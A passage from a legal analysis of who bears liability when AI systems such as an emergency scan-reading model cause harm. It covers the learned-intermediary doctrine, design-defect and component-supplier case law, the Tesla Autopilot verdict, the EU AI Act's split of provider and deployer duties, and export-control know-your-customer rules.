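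In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court added an exception for products advertised directly to patients. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant in the arm, to women on television and in magazines. The court thought a company that persuades patients to ask for a product can't argue that only doctors need to know its dangers. The court also said it would presume a warning was adequate if the company had followed federal advertising rules, though a patient could rebut that presumption. Few other states have adopted this exception, and Texas's highest court declined to apply it in 2012.

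Courts are most likely to apply the reasoning of the vaccine cases to an AI vendor, because organisations often buy AI to process everyone in a queue. The hospital's managers decided that the model would read all 100,000 scans, so nobody makes the kind of patient-by-patient decision that a doctor makes when prescribing a drug.

### The arguments over extending the doctrine to AI

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists a doctor from AI that advises patients. If software flags a drug interaction in a patient's record and the doctor decides what to do, the doctrine may still protect the developer from a failure-to-warn claim. If a chatbot tells a patient which drugs are safe together, no doctor reviews the advice, so the reason for the protection no longer applies. It is unsettled which legal theory then governs the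 developer's liability.

Many patients already receive such advice directly. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% reported using ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. The hospital could unintentionally move its own model into this category, for example by sending "clear" results to patients' phones before a doctor has read the scan.

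Court decisions offer little help with the hospital's version. The main ruling Etkin and Joralemon discuss is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product for design claims, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit filed in August 2025, relies on similar product-liability theories. Both cases concern chatbots that people used directly, so neither shows whether a reviewing doctor would protect a vendor from liability.

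*AI in Radiology* describes the doctrine as preventing patients from suing device makers directly. That is not always true, since Cornish sued Sterling directly and won.

A vendor can still reasonably argue for the doctrine. Telling a patient with a head injury that a model misses 4% of dangerous findings would do little good, while a radiologist might use the information. Protecting vendors that fully inform doctors also gives vendors a reason to disclose what they know. Nobody may be able to explain why a model marked a scan as clear, but doctors have safely prescribed many drugs without knowing exactly how they worked, by relying on trials and watching the patient. A doctor can check the model's answer more directly, by looking for a bleed on the scan.

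That last argument is weaker for AI that produces text. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is good at judging the product's risks for an individual patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis focused on children, considers a language model that gives a fluent but invented chain of evidence for its conclusion. The article argues that, under realistic working conditions, the doctor is less able than the developer to detect this failure. A doctor could look up every citation, but few would have time.

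*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, treats the doctrine as a useful analogy that fits less well when a doctor can't verify the system or when proper oversight depends on arrangements outside the doctor's control. In the hospital, for instance, managers set the number of scans per shift. If they allow only a minute for each, the doctor may accept the model's answer despite the vendor's warning.

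Fear of lawsuits may push doctors the same way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable who rejected an AI's recommendation. A doctor who suspects this may find it safer to agree with the model than to exercise the independent judgment the doctrine depends on.

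Doctors and hospitals have also begun to object to this role. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, asked for comments on generative AI, provider groups urged it to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but a vendor will still find it harder to call doctors the natural judges of its product when their own organisations have told the FDA that developers are better equipped to evaluate it.

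The analogy is usually weaker outside medicine. Doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose their licence for bad practice. Most people who use AI at work, including recruiters, programmers and benefits caseworkers, have no comparable licence for the decisions it informs, and many never meet the person affected. (Courts have separate rules for knowledgeable industrial buyers.) Courts could plausibly apply the doctrine to a prescription device whose output doctors actually check, but a vendor shouldn't count on it for a general-purpose model in an office.

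### The hospital's doctors and the three premises

The first premise is that the doctors understand the risk. The vendor has told the hospital about the 4%, but it may have told only the managers and lawyers. The vendor should send the warning to every reviewing doctor, including those who join later, and keep a record that they received it. The doctors also need to know which scans the vendor tested, which kinds of bleed the model tends to miss, and how the catch rate changed in the trial with planted scans.

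A specific warning is worth much more than a general one. Suppose the vendor finds that half of the 200 misses are in patients over 80, who account for a tenth of the cleared scans. A warning that "the model may miss some findings" gives the reviewer nothing to act on. If the reviewer knows about the older patients, the available 1,700 hours can go where they are most useful:

| Cleared scans | Number a year | Misses among them | Time for each scan |
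|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 9,520 | 100, or 1 in 95 | 5 minutes |
| Everyone else | 85,680 | 100, or 1 in 857 | 38 seconds |

The new schedule leaves less time for everyone else, so the vendor would have to test whether it catches more bleeds overall. The vendor could also test the warning, by giving it to half the reviewers before the trial and comparing the two groups' catch rates. If the rates are the same, the warning isn't protecting patients, though it may still help the vendor in court.

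The hospital's plan is weakest on the second premise, individual judgment. Cornish's doctors could have examined her eyes every few months and stopped the drug at the first sign of damage. The hospital's reviewer gets only one look at the scan, and a patient with an undetected bleed may die within hours.

Under section 6(d), the question would be whether the reviewers are in a position to reduce the risk, and the trial with planted scans gives the vendor evidence on this. If the doctors reliably catch 87.5% of the AI's misses, the vendor can argue that it warned people who were able to act. If they catch 39%, the vendor has reason to know that most patients whose bleeds the AI misses will go home despite the warning. The rule would then require the vendor to warn the patients. But an emergency patient, who may be unconscious, can do little with such a warning, so the vendor would have to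 change the product, change the review or refuse the sale.

The third premise is contact with the patient, but the hospital splits the work between two doctors. A radiologist reviews the scan and may never meet the patient. The emergency doctor does meet the patient, but might see only the word "clear" in the record and could reasonably assume that a colleague had read the scan in the ordinary way. The scan report should therefore state, for the emergency doctor, that a model read the scan first and what it tends to miss. A doctor whose patient has a worsening headache could then ask for a second reading. Without that information, the warning would reach only the radiologist, much as it reached only the nurse in *Reyes*.

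### When US law exempts decision-support software

The FDA also asks whether a professional can review an AI's recommendation, but it uses the answer to help determine whether the software is legally a medical device, and so whether the vendor may need the agency's authorisation before selling it. The answer doesn't determine who pays an injured patient.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that doesn't bind anyone by itself. The software must meet all four criteria:

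1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from certain tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

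The hospital's model analyses scans, so it fails the first criterion and is a device, however carefully a doctor reviews its output. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report, with a suggested diagnosis, for a professional to finalise. But its oversight applies if the software also analyses the image to produce those findings.

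The emergency setting would be a problem even if the software didn't analyze images. The FDA considers software for time-critical tasks to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records can avoid active regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

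The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and for which groups of patients its performance is uncertain. The software should also alert the doctor when information about a patient is missing or unexpected. These recommendations would make a good outline for the hospital vendor's warning, although its model can't qualify for the exemption.

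Software that a doctor can properly review is the best candidate for the learned-intermediary doctrine. But if it meets all four criteria, it isn't legally a device, so section 6 of the Restatement doesn't directly cover it and its vendor would have to argue by analogy. The scan model is much closer to the prescription devices that section 6 covers, but it is harder to show that its reviewers have time to exercise judgment.

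The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for views and changes no policy. It proposes to assess risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market at the time used generative AI in a regulated way.

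Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a company building a device on another company's general-purpose model would have to evaluate the finished device, while the model's developer could choose to file information about the model with the FDA. The device maker could rely on that file with the developer's permission. A developer that knows of a serious weakness would still be unwise to leave it out, since the device maker can't warn doctors about a problem it hasn't been told about.

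### A product no reasonable doctor would prescribe

Some products are too dangerous to sell, whatever the label says. Under section 6(c) of the Restatement, a drug or medical device is defective in design if its foreseeable risks so outweigh its foreseeable therapeutic benefits that reasonable health-care providers, knowing both, would not prescribe it for any class of patients.

The test strongly favours manufacturers. For most products, an injured person can try to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Under section 6(c), showing that isn't enough, as the defence lawyers' blog Drug and Device Law notes. If a court applied the test to the scan model, a patient could prove that the vendor should have made the model flag doubtful scans and still lose. Critics argue that hardly any product could fail the test, and one court said it would never allow liability. Courts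 have rarely used it.

Thalidomide's design isn't defective under section 6(c) because the drug benefits some patients, and one suitable group is enough. It caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it around 1960, but doctors now prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for a complication of leprosy. Protecting pregnant women depends on warnings and on strict controls over who receives the drug.

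The scan model would probably pass too. A remote clinic might do 2,000 head scans a year at night, when no radiologist is available. About 100 of them would show a dangerous finding. The model would flag 96 of those immediately, and a radiologist would still read every scan the next day. A reasonable doctor could well want that, even knowing that the model would miss the other four. But its usefulness at the clinic doesn't protect the hospital's patients, who might be sent home based on its output after a one-minute review.

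A vendor can use the test for its own decisions if it applies the test to each use separately. It should ask radiologists who have no stake in the sale whether any reasonable radiologist, knowing the miss rate and the catch rate, would let this model clear emergency scans under the hospital's schedule. It should count only benefits to patients, as section 6(c) does, because the hospital's savings on staff don't compensate anyone for a missed bleed.

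Even in this form, the test suits medicine better than other fields. A patient who takes a drug bears its risks and receives its benefits, so a doctor can weigh the two on the patient's behalf. A pedestrian near a self-driving car bears some of the risk but may receive none of the benefit. For uses like that, the vendor would need to ask whether a reasonable expert acting for the people at risk would accept the system, which is a stricter test than whether the buyer's expert would accept it.

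## Decide who must supply the safeguards

Even a perfect warning to the hospital's doctors doesn't address a patient's claim that the vendor should have built a safeguard into the model. The vendor would reply that the hospital had promised to supply a reviewing doctor as the safeguard. Makers of factory machinery used to reply similarly, because they often sold machines without guards and expected buyers to add them.

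### The press that arrived without guards

One evening in June 1966, a foreman at the Regina Corporation's plant in Rahway, New Jersey, moved John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high school student, to a ten-ton punch press he had never used. The foreman showed him how it worked and left. Bexiga placed small metal discs on the press by hand, about one every ten seconds, and pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram that punched holes in them. After about 40 minutes, he reached in to straighten a disc just as his foot pressed the pedal. The ram crushed his right hand, and he lost fingers.

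Havir Manufacturing sold the press in 1961 with a guard on its flywheel and no other safety device. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's opinion in *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972), Andrew Gass, an engineer who testified for Bexiga, said Havir could have fitted a gate to keep hands away from the ram, or two buttons so far apart that the operator needed both hands to start the press. Manufacturers generally put such buttons on large presses. Gass conceded that they customarily left buyers to add safety devices to smaller ones, but said buyers "almost never" did.

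Havir won in the lower courts, and *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 1971) is still a good statement of the vendor's case. Trade custom and a state law both made the factory owner responsible for guards. No single device would suit every job the press could do. If Havir had refused to deliver the press without guards, Regina could have bought a similar one from another manufacturer.

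The state's highest court reversed that decision and ordered a new trial. The court refused to leave safety to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser", in a passage quoted in Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*. It reasoned that the only way to be certain every press had a safety device was to make the manufacturer fit one wherever that was feasible. A jury could infer a design defect from the lack of any device, unless a device would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes. Later courts have cited the case for the view that the duty to design a reasonably safe product is non-delegable, meaning it stays with the manufacturer even if the buyer agrees to carry it out.

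The ruling also weakens the argument about rival manufacturers. If they all have to fit guards, a buyer can't get an unguarded press by going elsewhere.

Much depends on what is feasible. Gass accepted that a gate might have to change with the job, and that it would get in the way of someone punching holes in a four-foot pipe. But the two buttons would work for any normal use. The hospital's vendor could build something similar into its software, which could refuse to release a "clear" result until a doctor has recorded a reading without seeing the model's answer. That feature would work the same way in every hospital. The number of doctors and the length of their shifts are more like the gate, since they depend on the site. By the reasoning in *Bexiga*, the vendor should build the lock and has a better argument for leaving the staffing to the hospital. (New York's highest court also refused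 to let a manufacturer pass on its loss in *Rosado*, although the buyer had promised to fit the guards.)

### The buyer that turned down an alarm

New York's rule is more favorable to vendors. On 26 September 1988, a school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the Huntington Coach company, in the company's parking yard. The manufacturer, Thomas Built Buses, sold as an option an alarm that sounded whenever a driver put the bus into reverse, but Huntington hadn't bought it.

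Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, had made that choice deliberately, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). He had worked for the company for over 30 years and had led the state's association of school bus owners. The yard was in a residential neighbourhood where people already complained about noise, and Clifford said the alarm "screams". He told his drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn before reversing.

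The court held that Thomas wasn't liable for leaving out the alarm. DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, restated the three conditions that protect a manufacturer when a buyer declines optional safety equipment:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the safety feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
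3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in its own intended use.

The exception requires that a safety feature be available to the buyer. If a vendor sells only one version of its model, with no lock, the hospital has nothing to decline, so the exception doesn't apply however firmly the hospital promises to review the scans. Suppose instead that the vendor offers the lock, but the hospital refuses it because it would slow the emergency department, and promises a one-minute review instead. The promised review is then a substitute for the declined safety feature, as Clifford's horn was.

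The hospital must also understand the model thoroughly, so its managers need the same full warning as its doctors.

The model probably has a normal use that is reasonably safe without the lock. A hospital could use it only to decide which scans its radiologists read first, while they still read them all. Using it to clear 95,200 scans a year would be hard to call safe without an effective review, given the vendor's own judgment of the model's reliability. The vendor could argue that one safe use is enough, but the hospital's actual plan still matters when the court asks who was better placed to weigh the risk.

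Clifford knew the yard, the neighbours and the drivers better than any bus manufacturer. The hospital likewise knows its staffing and its patients, but it can't weigh the risk of a one-minute review without knowing the catch rate. If the vendor has run a trial with planted scans and kept the results to itself, the vendor is better placed to weigh that risk. If the vendor has shared the results, the hospital can make an informed choice like the one that protected Thomas.

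The exception can apply even if the buyer's substitute for the missing feature doesn't work. DiFiore noted that there was no evidence the driver in *Scarangella* had sounded the horn, and Scarangella testified that she hadn't heard one. The employer had failed to manage the risk, "yet the manufacturer received the benefit of the exception". By that logic, a hospital's pledge to oversee an AI system could protect the vendor from a design claim even if the hospital broke the pledge.

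*Fasolas* also shows that the exception can apply when the person who chooses the equipment isn't the one in danger. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader for two days, and a small tree slid into its open cab and killed him. A door kit costing $800 to $1,000 might have saved him, but the rental company hadn't bought one. A lower court had ruled that the exception couldn't cover sales to rental companies, partly because the person who chose the equipment ran no risk from using it. DiFiore disagreed and ordered a new trial, at which the manufacturer could try to show that the three conditions were met. So a hospital manager could also count as an informed buyer, even though the manager faces no risk from the scanner.

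The exception has limits. It covers only design claims under New York law. Scarangella had also offered no specific evidence that the bus was unreasonably dangerous without the alarm, whereas the patient would have the vendor's figures as evidence. In another case, published by the New York Courts, an appeal court refused to dismiss a design claim over a tractor that a dealer had bought without its standard rollover protection and then resold.

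*Bexiga* and *Scarangella* conflict less than they seem to. In *Scarangella*, the alarm had a real drawback in Huntington's yard, and Huntington, an experienced buyer, weighed it. In *Bexiga*, as far as the evidence showed, Regina simply ran the press as it had arrived. A vendor that wants to rely on the buyer's choice should therefore offer the safeguard, explain what would happen without it, and keep the buyer's written reasons for refusing it.

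### What the vendor knows about the buyer

The product's design is the main issue in both cases. The American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts* also has three negligence rules that depend on what a supplier knows about the people who will use its product. The rules refer to "chattels" (movable goods), so a vendor could argue that they don't cover software that runs in the cloud.

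Under Section 388, a supplier that knows its product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and has no reason to believe the users will realise this, must take reasonable care to warn them. The supplier can sometimes leave it to the buyer to pass the warning on. Under the Institute's commentary, that depends on how great the danger is, how far the supplier can trust the buyer to do so, and how hard it would be to reach the users directly.

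Courts have used this section to protect suppliers that sell to knowledgeable companies. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, cites a case in which chemical companies sold paint ingredients in bulk to a paint manufacturer. A federal court in Maryland held that the suppliers had no duty to warn the paint's eventual users. Unlike the learned-intermediary doctrine, this rule doesn't require a professional to decide about each person at risk, so an AI vendor could invoke it when selling to an industrial buyer with its own engineers. It can't help the vendor much if the buyer understands the danger but has no workable way to control it.

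Section 389 addresses that situation. A supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that the product is unlikely to be made reasonably safe before a use it should expect, even if it warned the buyer. The section protects people who don't know of the danger, and those who know of it but aren't careless in exposing themselves to it. An emergency patient would usually qualify.

This rule is the closest of the three to the hospital's offer. The hospital accepts that the model isn't safe by itself but says that review will make it safe. If the trial with planted scans shows that review won't, the vendor has reason to know that the model will be used without being made safe, and the vendor's warning is no defence under section 389.

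In *Maguire v. Pabst Brewing Co* (Carter, 1986), the Supreme Court of Iowa explained that the section imposes liability "even though warning" has been given. A woman who had been drinking Pabst in a tavern drove away drunk and hit the car in which James Maguire was riding. Maguire sued the brewer, partly on the theory that Pabst knew its beer was unlikely to be made safe before people drank it. Both sides argued about whether Pabst should have warned drinkers, and Carter wrote that they had misunderstood the section. He quoted a treatise saying that a buyer's knowledge of the danger once defeated a claim against the manufacturer, as it did in the saw-wheel case of 1870, but no longer necessarily does.

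Maguire still lost on this point. The court had already decided that the dangers of beer were too well known to require a warning, and Carter thought it would be contradictory to treat beer as so abnormally dangerous that even a warning wasn't enough. The scan model's vendor would have a poor argument if it used *Maguire* to claim that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, since few patients know that a model might clear their scan, let alone how often it is wrong.

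Courts rarely base a decision on section 389. Most injured people can more easily bring a design claim, which doesn't require proof that the supplier knew the buyer would fail to make the product safe. The section is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat an AI vendor. It is more useful before the sale, when the vendor can ask itself whether it really expects this buyer to make the system safe.

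Section 390 covers recipients who are unfit to use the product at all. A supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely, because of youth, inexperience or something similar, to use the product in an unreasonably dangerous way. Florida's highest court relied on this principle in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), when it allowed a woman to recover damages from a shop that had sold a rifle to her former boyfriend while he was drunk. He then shot her and left her paralysed.

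An AI vendor might face a comparable claim if it sold the scan model to a clinic that promised review by radiologists but plainly had no radiologists. Some courts won't apply section 390 to an outright sale, because the seller has given up control of the product. That objection is weaker when the vendor runs the model on its own servers and can cut off the clinic's access at any time.

### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

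A vendor of a general-purpose model could also argue in its defence that it supplied only part of the product. Suppose a software company builds a scan reader on the vendor's model and sells it to the hospital. The vendor would say that the software company made the finished product and should have supplied the safeguards.

Mansfield, who had defended the chemical company DuPont in cases like these, argues that US courts consistently protect such suppliers. If a component has many uses, was made properly and is hazardous only in one type of finished product, the maker of that product is responsible. But if the component is dangerous in most or all of its uses, its supplier may have to design around the danger or warn about it.

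This protection can apply even when the supplier knows a good deal about the danger. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment Co.*, a chain in a machine for cleaning chitterlings (pig intestines) caught a worker's gloved hand, and she sued the company that supplied the chain. The company knew of the danger and had even redesigned the cleaning machine to remove it. A federal appeals court still overturned the jury's verdict against the company. Mansfield defends the rule mainly on grounds of cost. Without it, a supplier of chains or valves would have to study every machine that used them, which could make cheap parts too expensive to sell.

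That reasoning suits a company that sells access to the same model to thousands of developers. It is less convincing once a buyer has described its plan in detail and the vendor has tested the model for that use, because the vendor has already gathered the information.

How far Mansfield's rule protects a vendor also depends on the kind of failure. It gives little protection to the vendor of a language model that confidently states falsehoods, because that danger is present in most of the model's uses, including law, medicine and customer service. A general model's failure to see small bleeds in the brain is a problem only in medicine. But courts have had few cases in which to apply these rules to AI models.

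A supplier also loses protection if it helps design the finished product. In one of Mansfield's examples, DuPont advised a manufacturer on its formula and ran quality tests, and a court held DuPont liable. Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement similarly makes a component supplier liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component and the integration makes the product defective. An AI vendor whose engineers adapt a model to the hospital's scans, write its instructions or set its threshold for flagging a scan would find it hard to claim that it supplied only a part.

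The scan model in our example arrives ready to read scans, so it isn't a component. Mansfield discusses a company that made a safety suit for munitions workers and called it merely one part of a larger safety system. The court rejected this argument because the suit was a product with its own function. A court would probably also reject a vendor's claim that its model is one part of a hospital's "human-AI system".

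### The driver who agreed to watch the road

In 2025 a jury considered a case in which a driver had promised to supervise an automated system and someone else died. George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed but required the driver to stay in charge. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

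The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out how clearly McGee had accepted responsibility. To use the steering feature, he had to accept that he should use it only if he was willing to pay close attention and take over at any time. A message repeated this instruction whenever he switched the feature on. He testified that he understood it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. The opposing side's own expert agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

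Tesla also had records of how badly he kept the promise. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He frequently pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the fatal journey, Autopilot had already locked him out once. According to the manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane rural road. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

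Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused because an accident can have more than one legal cause. McGee had accepted his duty to drive safely, but he had also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, a form of automation bias.

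In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reported, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed $19.5 million of the first amount and $23.1 million of the second, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Punitive damages of $200 million brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately, according to Fortune (2025).

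His promise therefore seems to have reduced the compensation Tesla owed, which was about $43 million of the $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have tried to collect the whole $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement. The punitive damages were larger than the victims' entire losses.

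Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict. The company argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that its design met or exceeded industry standards. It also argued that nobody could show that a different design would have kept McGee's eyes on the road, since people drop their phones in ordinary cars too. Tesla added that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owed, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them further.

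The victims' lawyers said Tesla could have built in three safeguards: software that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, better driver monitoring, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and US accident investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. An expert for the victims also proposed suspending the steering feature for a week after three lockouts. The lawyers also cited Tesla's publicity, including a film in which a caption described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

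Tesla's best argument is about causation. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and apparently no comparable car could brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla's argument about industry standards is weaker, at least in principle, because *Bexiga* shows that a whole industry can leave out a feasible safeguard. The case for suspending Autopilot is strong, since 23 lockouts would have triggered the one-week suspension several times over and Tesla already had the data.

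Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling made public in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported Tesla on behalf of four business groups. The groups argued that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety technology without several others, so companies will stop offering such features. They also warned that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

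The appeals court may still reverse the verdict, and juries haven't always blamed Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car, who had made no promise to anyone.

The hospital's vendor has a harder case than Tesla in one respect. McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, so a jury could easily blame him. A doctor who spends one minute on each scan because the hospital allows no more is much harder to blame. If the vendor's software records that reviewers approve scans in four seconds, the vendor will also have evidence of inadequate supervision, comparable to Tesla's record of 23 lockouts.

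### How the EU divides the work

After someone is hurt, US courts decide who should have supplied a safeguard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns that responsibility in advance for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment and in many medical devices. Under the Act, the vendor is usually the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

| Task | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the hospital) |
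|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Instructions | State the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Use the system as instructed |
| After delivery | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor use, keep the logs it controls, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

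Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market. The provider must build in those that are technically feasible, and it can specify others for the deployer to carry out. The system must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to address the remaining risks through controls, information and training.

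This is close to the division that *Bexiga* suggests for the hospital. The vendor would have to consider building the lock, and the hospital would have to find doctors with enough time and authority. A promise from the hospital to do everything wouldn't relieve the vendor of its part. Each can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing in its own duties.

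Injured patients don't receive the fines, but leaving out a required oversight feature could make their claims much easier to prove. Under the EU's new product liability rules, courts presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

These duties don't yet apply to the scan model. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. For the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, they agreed to move the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. One is to give developers who build on a model the information they need about its capabilities and limits. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military,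 defence or national security purposes.

Under Article 25, a hospital can also become the provider of a high-risk system. This happens if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, for example from drafting letters with a general-purpose assistant to reading emergency scans. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still supply information and technical help unless it had clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

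It is risky for a vendor to add that sentence to its terms and then sell the assistant to a hospital that has already explained its plan. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the vendor's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions. If a salesperson has recommended the assistant for emergency scans, the vendor will struggle to argue that the hospital changed its purpose.

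## Check the buyer's assurances before and after delivery

Even where the law requires the hospital to assign competent reviewers, the vendor can't assume that it has. The oversight pledge is a statement by a buyer that wants the product, and exporters have had to judge such statements for decades. The most developed rules for judging them cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a computer chip that can run a scan reader or simulate a weapon.

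### How an exporter decides whether to believe a buyer

In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter works through these steps:

1. Classify the item. Sensitive items have a code on the Commerce Control List, and the code and the destination largely determine whether the sale needs a licence.
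2. Identify the end user and the end use. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if it is going to a prohibited user or for a prohibited purpose. BIS names many such users on its Entity List.
3. Obtain the buyer's written end-use assurance.
4. Look for red flags, meaning circumstances that don't fit the buyer's account.
5. Resolve the red flags or stop.

Under *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter who sees nothing wrong can generally rely on what the buyer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to inquire. If the inquiry doesn't explain the problem, the exporter should either refuse the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

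The guidance gives the examples of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation or training, and a buyer who doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway. It also describes a customer who says it won't make advanced chips but orders equipment that has hardly any other use. Another signed denial from that customer would add nothing, because the order contradicts it.

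### When an exporter "knows"

Many of these rules apply only if the exporter knows about the prohibited user or use. US export law defines knowledge broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. US anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988 to catch companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking about the payments.

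The BIS guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind". A company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use is still liable, and would usually face a harsher penalty. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so the company needs a way to get warnings to someone senior enough to stop a sale.

The text of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a higher threshold. An exporter must notify its national authority if it is "aware" that an unlisted item is intended for certain uses, such as chemical or nuclear weapons, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. The authority then decides whether the export needs a licence. A similar rule covers surveillance technology intended for repression or serious human rights violations. The European Commission says in its guidance on that rule that awareness requires positive knowledge, so a possibility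 of misuse isn't enough, but it also expects exporters to investigate. Member states can extend the first rule to exporters who have only grounds for suspicion.

Neither definition governs an ordinary sale to a local hospital. In that case, a patient's lawyer would more likely argue that the vendor should have known the review would fail. But a vendor that tells its sales team not to ask how many doctors will do the review is acting like an exporter that self-blinds, and a court could draw a similar conclusion.

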